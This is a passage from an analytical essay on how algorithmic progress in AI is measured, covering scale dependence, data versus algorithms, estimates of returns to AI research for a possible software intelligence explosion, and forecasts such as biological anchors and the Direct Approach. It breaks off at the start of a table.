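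The same power of 0.42 also means that A has no single value even for a fixed amount of compute. An LSTM would need 26 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but a transformer would need only about 10 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the curves were parallel, the two factors would be equal. Measuring "more capability from the same compute" therefore gives a different value of A from measuring "the same capability from less compute", and the difference grows with scale.

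Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute may explain most algorithmic progress and the passage of time little of it. If so, measured software quality could have grown at a steady rate because spending on compute did. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 21,400× total in the first version of the Gundlach paper with the gain the same innovations would have produced from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain falls to 155×, and the halving time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155× still comes from the one-time switch to the transformer. The text of the Gundlach paper gives an even smaller gain at that scale, about 20×, so the exact slowdown is uncertain.

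Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 models as at the scale of 2018 models, and no algorithms improved in between. As he understands it, Ho and colleagues' method would count this as a further tenfold improvement, or about 1.4× a year over seven years. He finds it confusing to call this algorithmic progress, since the algorithms stayed the same.

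The method may not make this mistake. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers of different sizes and dates. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones that used the same compute, the fit should show no progress after 2018. Byrnes replied that he meant the result was easy to misunderstand, not that the study had made an error. The reader is right in principle, but compute rose over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate in practice. Ho and colleagues also tried giving transformers their own scaling exponents, and those equations predicted slightly worse than the preferred one. This is some evidence that transformers' exponents aren't very different, although the data were noisy enough that the fit could have missed a big difference. Scale dependence probably explains part of the measured rate of 2.7× a year,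 but nobody has refitted the data in a way that shows how much.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs in the first version of the paper used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team fitted its curves only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, so the slope for LSTMs comes from less than a tenfold range of compute. The team then extended it to about 10²³ FLOP, a million times more. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale.

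The result is very sensitive to the slope. The team's exponent for transformers is 0.094, and a gain that grows as C^0.42 implies an exponent of about 0.066 for LSTMs. To illustrate, if the true LSTM exponent were 0.071, the advantage at 2023 compute would be almost four times smaller. Such changes can easily happen, as they did when the paper's revision halved the total.

The transformer exponent is fairly trustworthy because it falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another team found with the same way of splitting text into tokens. The LSTM exponent has no such check, and researchers have published little about scaling LSTMs, while they have spent years learning how to scale transformers. If better settings would make large LSTMs more efficient, the experiments overstate how much the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2021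 study of speech models in which transformers also had the steeper curve, but other studies have found that a network's design makes little difference to its scaling exponent.

The list of innovations is also incomplete. The paper takes its 2× figure for mixture of experts from other studies and treats it as the same at every scale. Forethought cites two much higher estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, both of which grow with compute. These estimates are inconsistent with each other, but they suggest that the paper may understate how much progress depends on scale.

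A reader of Byrnes's post listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the MIT team had not tested, and estimated the gain from one of them, an optimiser called Muon, at about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques matter but came after the period the paper studies, which ends in the first half of 2023. Reasoning models also came after that period, so the experiments can't show whether the faster progress of recent years depends on scale.

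There is little evidence on whether gains from post-training depend on scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought also mentions several studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Both points suggest that reinforcement learning works better on larger models, but nobody has measured its gain at different amounts of compute, as the MIT team did for transformers. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain why capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026, when, according to Epoch AI's explainer, training compute hardly grew.

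### Which improvements need a lot of compute?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) surveys a wider set of improvements. It follows the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families of models from one generation to the next, since training data should differ less within a family. It classes improvements as compute-independent if they already help small models, and as compute-dependent if they help only at large scale.

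Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common, so researchers classed it as compute-independent. Multi-query attention, by contrast, is compute-dependent. It reduces the memory a model needs, which hardly mattered for the small models used to test it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

The team then tested some of the improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Josephson uses other studies to estimate that the transformer gave a gain of 10× to 50× for large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains to compute-dependent advances.

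That share looks too high on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the transformer and its derivatives. If these gave a gain of 10× to 50× and the compute-independent advances gave 3.5×, the compute-dependent share is between 65% and 76%. This is close to the MIT team's 72%, but partly by luck. One of the three compute-independent advances was FlashAttention, which makes training faster on a given chip without reducing the number of operations, so it does not raise A as defined by FLOP. Leaving it out would probably increase the compute-dependent share.

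Josephson also recognises that advances don't divide cleanly into the two categories. He defines a compute-dependent advance as one that does little for small models, but the MIT experiments found that the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM with only 10¹⁵ FLOP. The transformer helped at every scale tested, and helped large models more. His team also classified many improvements from published descriptions instead of testing each one at several sizes. A technique that appears only in the largest models may need scale to work, or the builders of smaller models may just not have adopted it.

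### Better data

Scale and better training data are two possible explanations for high estimates of software progress. Epoch AI's explainer compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10× a year, software quality would have improved about a million-fold between them. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, since the two models are fairly similar in design.

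Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that most of the improvement came from the data. In Ho's summary of the argument, early developers trained models on largely unfiltered text from the web. Later ones filter it heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add synthetic text, which other AI models write. Much of this text targets tasks that developers want their models to do well. Millidge cites the Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, as one example of how far such data can reduce the compute needed.

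Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data made by human experts, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending is good evidence that data matters to these companies, but it does not show how much compute the data saves.

Direct comparisons of datasets show gains far smaller than a millionfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a study that trained models on many web datasets with 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the common datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. Synthetic data and distillation could add much more, especially in estimates that ignore the larger model's compute, as most do. But some studies meant to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced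 that better data accounts for all of it.

Byrnes breaks down one example in more detail. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open-source model nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, which is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes guesses how this might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
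|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations that training takes. Together they account for a 40× reduction, or about 1.7× a year. The algorithms alone account for 1.26× a year. Byrnes did not check the breakdown closely, and it is hard to reconcile with the figure Cunningham and colleagues use for the same period. They attribute a 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2's loss entirely to algorithmic progress. The two comparisons use different measures of capability, but better data should matter more for Byrnes's reasoning tasks than for loss, so his figure should be the larger one.

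### Why the statistics can't separate data from algorithms

Ho and colleagues' equation for 2012 to 2023 includes the number of tokens in a model's training data but not their quality. Suppose one developer finds text from which a model learns twice as much per token, and another invents a training method that lets a model learn twice as much from ordinary text. Both models train on the same number of tokens and reach the same lower loss. The equation gives both the same effective data, so it can't distinguish better data from a better training method.

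In Ho and colleagues' fit, most progress comes from effective data. Ho notes that this is consistent with Millidge's view but considers it weak evidence, because the split between data and parameters is so uncertain. Even a precise split would not settle the question, because a better algorithm can also increase effective data.

Comparing individual models does not necessarily help. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021, needed about ten times less compute than two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to get the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The reader attributed this to better methods. Byrnes replied that it could just as well be the data, since Gopher's training collection had 2.1 terabytes of books and the collection behind the other two had about 0.1. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of them is right.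 (The oldest of the three is also the most efficient, the opposite of what an equation that ties software quality to the date would predict.)

For reasoning models, the distinction between data and methods may not even make sense. Another reader argued that problems with checkable answers became valuable training data only after researchers developed reinforcement learning methods that could use them. Neither the data nor the methods would have achieved much alone, so there is no correct way to divide the improvement between them.

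A forecaster who cares only about total progress can ignore the distinction between better algorithms and expert-written data. The distinction matters more for predicting how progress will continue, because the cost of expert-written data rises in proportion to its quantity, while a company can reuse a better algorithm for free.

### Why gains from different years don't always multiply

An average rate over ten years implies that each year's gain multiplies all the earlier ones. This works if every improvement helps the same models on the same tasks. Suppose instead that stricter data filtering helps only small training runs, and a new network design helps only large ones:

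| | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filtering | 4× | 1× |
| New design | 1× | 5× |
| Both together | 4× | 5× |

A researcher who measures each improvement at the scale where it works best and multiplies the results will report a 20× gain, which no developer gets at either scale. The table is an illustration, but gains from data filtering may also shrink in practice as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that a developer with enough compute does best to leave the data unfiltered.

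Gains on different tasks cause the same problem. If one year's innovation makes a model five times as efficient at learning to translate and the next year's makes it five times as efficient at learning mathematics, multiplying the gains gives 25×, which applies to neither task. A combined benchmark score reduces the problem by including many tasks, but its mix of tests changes over time, so it may mostly reflect one kind of ability in the early years and another in later years.

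Some gains get counted twice, once as hardware and once as software. Byrnes suspects that this inflates Dario Amodei's guess that software improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to roughly 16,000× over seven years. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them slows training, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast, and the company might call that a software gain. But a forecaster who assumes the new chips run at 60% has already included the 1.5×, so multiplying by it again exaggerates progress. Several readers replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, and that 16,000× is therefore an unfair test of his claim. Byrnes thinks Amodei's remarks still imply a total of at least 3,000×.

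Distillation can lead to double counting. Byrnes gives the example of one developer who distils an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another who distils a newer, better Claude into one with 40 billion. The two small models might perform equally well. The second developer could use fewer parameters because the teacher model had improved, even if the distillation method had not. Multiplying progress in small models by progress in large ones would count the teacher's improvement twice.

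Other gains disappear when developers change methods. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs because it stopped them from memorising small datasets. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM on plentiful web text, removing dropout lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Someone recording advances year by year would have counted dropout when it was new, and multiplying together every advance since 2012 would still include its gain today.

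## How does a constant rate affect estimates of the returns to AI research?

Researchers estimate how productive AI research is by comparing the growth rate of software quality with the growth rate of the research that went into it. This comparison is central to the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional chips. Assuming a constant rate of software progress makes the calculation easy, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The basic calculation gives a value just below the threshold for acceleration if the rate is 3× a year, and twice the threshold if it is 10×.

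### The research equation

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

The left side is how much software quality, A, rises per year. F is research input, which combines researchers with the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

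gA = F^λ / A^β

With β = 0.5, for example, a research team of fixed size improves software at half the former percentage rate once A has quadrupled.

If AI systems do all the research, and software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much of it, F is proportional to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, and the threshold is r = 1. If research input grows exponentially, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

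Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. In the first case r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

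This equation may not apply well to automated research. Ho and Whitfill point out in their November 2025 article that Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research input many times within a few years. Taken literally, the equation also implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion need an extra parameter for how well researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results. He has also proposed an alternative equation in which the level of software limits how much extra research can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that this equation is harder to estimate.

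### From two growth rates to r

Estimating λ and β separately would take a detailed history of software quality. A constant growth rate provides a shortcut. If gA doesn't change, F^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ × gF = β × gA, where gF is the growth rate of research input. Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = gA / gF

Ho and Whitfill applied this formula to data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous growth rate at 1.1 a year for software (3× a year), 1.3 for compute (3.7×) and 0.85 for staff (2.3×).

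To combine compute and staff, they needed the compute elasticity, which is the percentage increase in research input from 1% more compute. In a competitive market, this should equal the share of the research budget that goes on compute, since a company would otherwise get more research by moving money from one input to the other. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 0.67:

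gF = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

But in a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed and only the supply of AI researchers grows. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula for combining compute and labour, holding chips fixed multiplies r by labour's share, 0.33, which reduces it to 0.32. AI systems would still speed up research, but the feedback would die out.

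Software progress of 10× a year is a continuous rate of 2.3, which gives r of about 2.0 before the correction and 0.66 after it. The table extends the calculation to other rates, as an illustration:

| Growth in A per year | r | r with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 33× | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 64× | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The first and last rows are the ends of the revised interval for 2012 to 2023, so uncertainty about the average alone can put r on either side of the threshold, even with fixed compute. The compute share matters less. Raising it from 59% to 75% lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93 at 3× a year, though the corrected value falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

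Ho and Whitfill also assume a constant rate when they combine data from different periods. The figure of 3× a year for software progress comes mainly from models published between 2012 and 2023, but their figures for staff and compute start in late 2022. Combining the two makes sense only if software kept improving at its earlier pace. If progress sped up to 10× a year, Ho's best guess for recent years, their estimate of r is less than half what it should be, because it compares recent growth in staff and compute with slower, earlier software progress.

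The comparison is also between software progress across the whole field and research at one company, OpenAI. OpenAI builds on academic work, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that work would lower gF and raise r, but nobody has good data on how much compute academic researchers used each year.

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute may be too small or too large. If research can't keep growing without more chips, no value of r would produce a software intelligence explosion. But better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and the correction leaves out this benefit. Eth and Davidson give the example of a future algorithm that can train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, which would let researchers run many more such experiments on the same hardware.

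### A series made from an average

In a second approach, Ho and Whitfill measured F by the number of research papers published each year. They took the counts from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and for language models they used papers classified under natural language processing and deep learning. They then estimated r by Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data better.

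The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide. Correcting for fixed compute brought all the central estimates below 1. Paper counts also miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on image recognition.

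The bigger problem is with the output data. The counts of papers are real annual figures, but there are no matching annual figures for A, so the calculation constructs them from the average rate. It sets A to 1 in the first year and multiplies it by the same factor each year.

Suppose the number of papers doubled in 2017 and stayed flat in 2018. Unusually fast growth in software quality in 2017 would suggest that progress responds strongly to extra research, while growth at the usual pace would suggest a weak response. But in a series constructed from a constant rate, software improves at the same rate in both years whatever really happened, so the series can't be used to estimate how output responded to the change in input.

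The data can then determine little more than the ratio of average output growth to average input growth. If research input grows steadily, λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.3 both give r = 1 and allow the same constant rate of software progress. But doubling research input overnight would double the rate of progress if λ = 1 and raise it by only 23% if λ = 0.3. Ho and Whitfill say that earlier estimates by this method put λ above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. They consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still reasonably accurate.

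That hope is plausible if the two averages are right. But r determines only whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ and β themselves. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15. If we ignore compute, each doubling of software quality in the first case takes 71% as long as the last, so after ten doublings the time per doubling has fallen to 3% of its original length. In the second case, it has fallen only to 35%.

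Computer chess does have real data on output over time. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's central estimate of r for chess is 0.8, compared with 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. But chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, so the lower figure doesn't show that the other estimates are too high.

### When the rate changes

The shortcut leaves out a term that matters if software progress is speeding up or slowing down. Taking logarithms of gA = F^λ / A^β and following both sides over time gives:

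growth rate of gA = λ × gF − β × gA

At a constant rate the left side is zero, which gives the shortcut. Otherwise, dividing by β × gF and rearranging gives:

r = gA/gF + (growth rate of gA) / (β × gF)

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relationship in different notation, then set the left side to zero. They justify this step by citing the "smooth, steady historical rate of algorithmic progress", but the main estimate they use assumes a steady rate. They don't expect the shortcut to hold if AI systems start to accelerate research, and they list measuring r without it as future work.

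Suppose software progress rises from 3× to 6× a year over two years while research input keeps growing at 1.15. The continuous rate of software progress rises from 1.10 to 1.79, so the rate itself grows by about 0.24 a year. At the midpoint the rate is 1.40, and the shortcut gives r = 1.40/1.15, or about 1.2. With β = 1, the second term adds 0.24/1.15, or about 0.2, for a total of 1.4. If progress had slowed from 6× to 3× instead, the average would be the same, but the second term would be negative and r would be about 1.0.

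The size of the second term depends on β, which a series built from an average can't reveal:

| β | Second term | r at the midpoint | λ this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

If doubling research can't more than double the pace of progress, λ is at most 1. The last column then rules out the bottom two rows, so β is at most about 0.65 and r is at least 1.5, which makes the value of 1.4 slightly too low. With fixed compute, even r = 2.1 falls to about 0.7.

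The shortcut works much better when the rate changes slowly. If the same rise from 3× to 6× took 11 years, the second term for β = 1 would be only about 0.04. Over long periods, choosing the right average therefore matters much more than knowing exactly how the rate changed along the way. OpenAI's data cover only about three years, during which reasoning models arrived, so the missing term could be large.

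A rise in the rate doesn't necessarily mean that r is higher than the shortcut suggests, because research input may have grown faster than anyone measured. AI assistance is an obvious possible cause. Suppose r is 0.96 and β is 1. Research input would then have to grow 5.6× a year at the midpoint, instead of 3.2×, to produce the acceleration in the illustration. If AI coding tools supplied the difference, someone who counted only staff and chips would overestimate the returns to research.

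Developers may well be getting this kind of help. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure but leave it out of their estimate of research growth because they don't know how much of total research spending this use of compute represents.

An illustration shows why the share matters. If the use of these coding models rose from 0.05% to 5% of research spending, it would add only about 5% to research input over the six months. Over a year at that pace, r would fall from 1 to about 0.9. If it rose from 0.5% to 50%, r would fall to about 0.5. (Both cases weight the growth by its share of spending at each moment, which is small for most of the period.)

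### Does a faster rate make an explosion more likely?

Eth and Davidson think 3× a year is too low because it leaves out post-training. They note that the price of running a language model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, but they consider this too fast for software progress alone, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows 4× a year. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for research input, this would give r = 1.2, or 0.40 with fixed compute.

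Their own estimate of r starts instead from the computer vision figure of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). They raise it because post-training multiplies the gains from better training, and because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run. They suggest that each of these might double r. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

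In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a more detailed version of these adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
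| Researchers have no larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. Several steps depend on judgment, and three of them depend directly on average rates of software progress. The starting estimate uses a nine-month doubling time for image recognition. The step from 3 to 1.7 multiplies by 9/16, because Hernandez and Brown found a 16-month doubling time when they held the level of capability fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to the discovery of algorithms that work only on larger hardware. The last step assumes that training methods keep improving about tenfold every two years until 2030.

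That explanation is doubtful, because Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time stays below eight months even at a fixed accuracy of 60%. Without this step, but with the rule that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, the final estimate would be about 2.1 instead of 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden's treatment of capability also accounts for much of the gap between their result and Ho and Whitfill's. Ho and Whitfill count a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden argue that a developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, which is worth about two doublings in the number of researchers. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Applying their factor of two to Ho and Whitfill's figures for fixed compute would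 raise 0.32 to 0.64 at 3× a year, and 0.66 to about 1.3 at 10×. At 10×, whether progress accelerates therefore depends on this assumption.

In his February 2026 explainer for Epoch AI, Ho agrees that correcting the rate makes an explosion look more likely, a point he credits to Eth and Davidson. But he argues that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up training compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, and that this progress could stop if the number of chips stays fixed.

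Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen with a deliberately extreme equation. They let C stand for capability and T for training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

The multiplier is A or T, whichever is smaller. Suppose A is already far larger than T. Capability is then T², and the usual measure of software quality, which divides capability by training compute, equals T. If developers increase compute 4× a year, measured software quality will also grow 4× a year, even if nobody invents anything. If compute stops growing, so does capability, and a new algorithm won't raise it until there are enough chips to use it.

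Reality is surely less extreme, but even partial dependence on scale would lower r. Suppose, for illustration, that measured software progress is 3× a year and that larger training runs account for 1.63× of it, the rate at which the MIT team extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Research then accounts for only about 1.8×. With the same growth in research input, r falls from 0.96 to 0.53 before the correction for fixed compute, and to less than 0.2 after it.

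A faster measured rate can therefore raise or lower the odds of an explosion, depending on why the rate is faster. More productive research makes an explosion more likely, while a benefit from scaling up training compute would disappear when scaling stopped. Ho thinks the overall effect is unclear. The evidence on scale comes largely from small experiments, and automated researchers might find improvements that need less compute.

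### Is current feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much today's AI systems would have to help researchers for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities and compare the result with 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

For the first, they take software progress and research growth to both be 3× a year, so r = 1. For the third, they estimate that a 1% increase in training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, and assume that a 1% improvement in software does the same. The condition then holds if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5).

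Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true feedback is probably even weaker. They also expect the feedback to be getting stronger, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

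The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. If we change only that rate, from 3× to 10×, r rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point. The same 9% would then be enough. The result flips at about 7× a year, which is within the range of recent estimates. (MIRI's median estimate, for catch-up progress only, is 16× a year.)

But changing only the rate is probably a mistake, because a higher estimate of software progress often comes from a lower estimate of what compute contributes. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues got 6× a year using the Llama models, among which increasing compute by 1% adds only about 0.036 points when converted to the Epoch index. If software and compute affect capability equally, better software must also add less. Using both of their figures raises r to 1.6 but lowers the third quantity from 6.5 to 3.6. The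 threshold is then about 17%, so the faster rate makes almost no difference to the conclusion.

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that could happen if AI systems improved only some parts of training. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each take half the compute, and AI makes the first vastly more efficient but can't improve the second. The total compute needed falls by about half, and then progress stalls. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

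AI systems might also get much better at optimising their own software without improving as much at other work, especially work whose results are hard to check. Software progress would then accelerate more than growth in the wider economy.

The 15% threshold also leaves out economic feedback. More capable systems earn their developers more money, which can pay for more chips and data. That spending could make AI progress accelerate even when the feedback through software research is too weak to do so alone.

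## How does a constant rate affect forecasts of AI capability?

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability use the average rate of algorithmic progress. The forecaster projects training compute, multiplies it by software quality (A), and finds the year in which effective compute passes the amount that the capability should require. Assuming a constant rate lets the forecaster calculate A for every future year. This is a reasonable shortcut for a year or two. Over longer periods the errors compound, and software progress may slow down if companies stop expanding their research so quickly.

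### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when transformative AI would arrive, defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the training compute it would need from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that software efficiency doubled every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the biological comparison. She also assumed that the price of compute halved every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run doubled every two years after 2025. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

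A doubling every 2.5 years is only 1.3× a year. Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which implies 1.7×. She assumed slower progress because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow task like image classification, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She acknowledged that this part was weak, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

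In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's later estimate of 3× a year, and concludes that this parameter caused most of the error in her forecast. He considers the forecast about twenty years too late, judging by current forecasts, because transformative AI has not arrived.

Suppose that effective compute has to grow by ten orders of magnitude, that prices and spending change as Cotra assumed, and that software has no ceiling. This takes about 26 years if software improves 1.3× a year, 20 years at 1.7× and 13 years at 3×. Cotra's adjustment of Hernandez and Brown's result from 1.7× to 1.3× therefore accounts for about six of the 13 years of delay, and the estimate would still have been about seven years too long without it. Alexander attributes Hernandez and Brown's low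 result to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's figures show that easy targets account for only part of the gap between 1.7× and 3×.

In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph attributes the late date to the starting level of A instead of its growth. Cotra guessed that algorithms in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and so on. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning at the time. In the illustration, an error of one order of magnitude in the starting level moves the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates, so the level would have to be badly wrong to explain a twenty-year error by itself.

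Another reader, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, suggests that social pressure may have more or less settled the final date in advance. If so, a higher rate of software progress would only have led to changes elsewhere that kept the date sounding reasonable. The reader doesn't claim to know whether this happened, but it is possible, so correcting one number might not have produced a correct forecast.

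Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI systems speeding up research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, but it still started from slow growth in effective compute. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* re-runs his model with newer data from Epoch AI and puts that growth at about 12× a year, against 2.5× in the original. (Alexander gives 10.7× and 3.6×.) With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

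### The Direct Approach model

To set its threshold, Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model uses the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate how much compute an AI system would need before a human judge struggled to tell its scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI thought this estimate was probably too high and lowered it. The Direct Approach then projects spending, hardware and software, and counts transformative AI as achieved when effective compute exceeds the threshold.

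Epoch AI took its rate of software progress from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers. The rate was 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5×, a year, with an 80% interval of 1.8× to 6×. Epoch AI multiplied this rate by a factor, based on a poll of its own staff, to account for the difference between image classifiers and transformative models. In the published specification the median factor is about 0.66, which would lower the rate from 2.5× to 1.8× a year. According to its update log, Epoch AI changed the 80% interval twice in 2023, from 2.2×–5.6× to 1.6×–4.5× and then to 1.8×–6×.

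Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for modelling such variables as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". The Direct Approach model addresses part of this objection by running many simulations and drawing a different rate for each, so the forecast reflects uncertainty about the average. But within each simulation the rate stays the same until total software gains approach a ceiling, typically around 160,000×. No simulation includes a burst of progress, or a slowdown caused by a cut in research spending.

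The model's median date was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084 or never. Epoch AI presented these numbers as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its authors' overall view, and contrasted the model with models that include the economic causes of those trends.

### How errors compound

Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large ones over several years. The table shows this for the two most common estimates and the ends of Ho's 80% interval for recent progress. The last column assumes that training compute grows 4× a year.

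| Growth in A per year | Growth in A over five years | Years until effective compute is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
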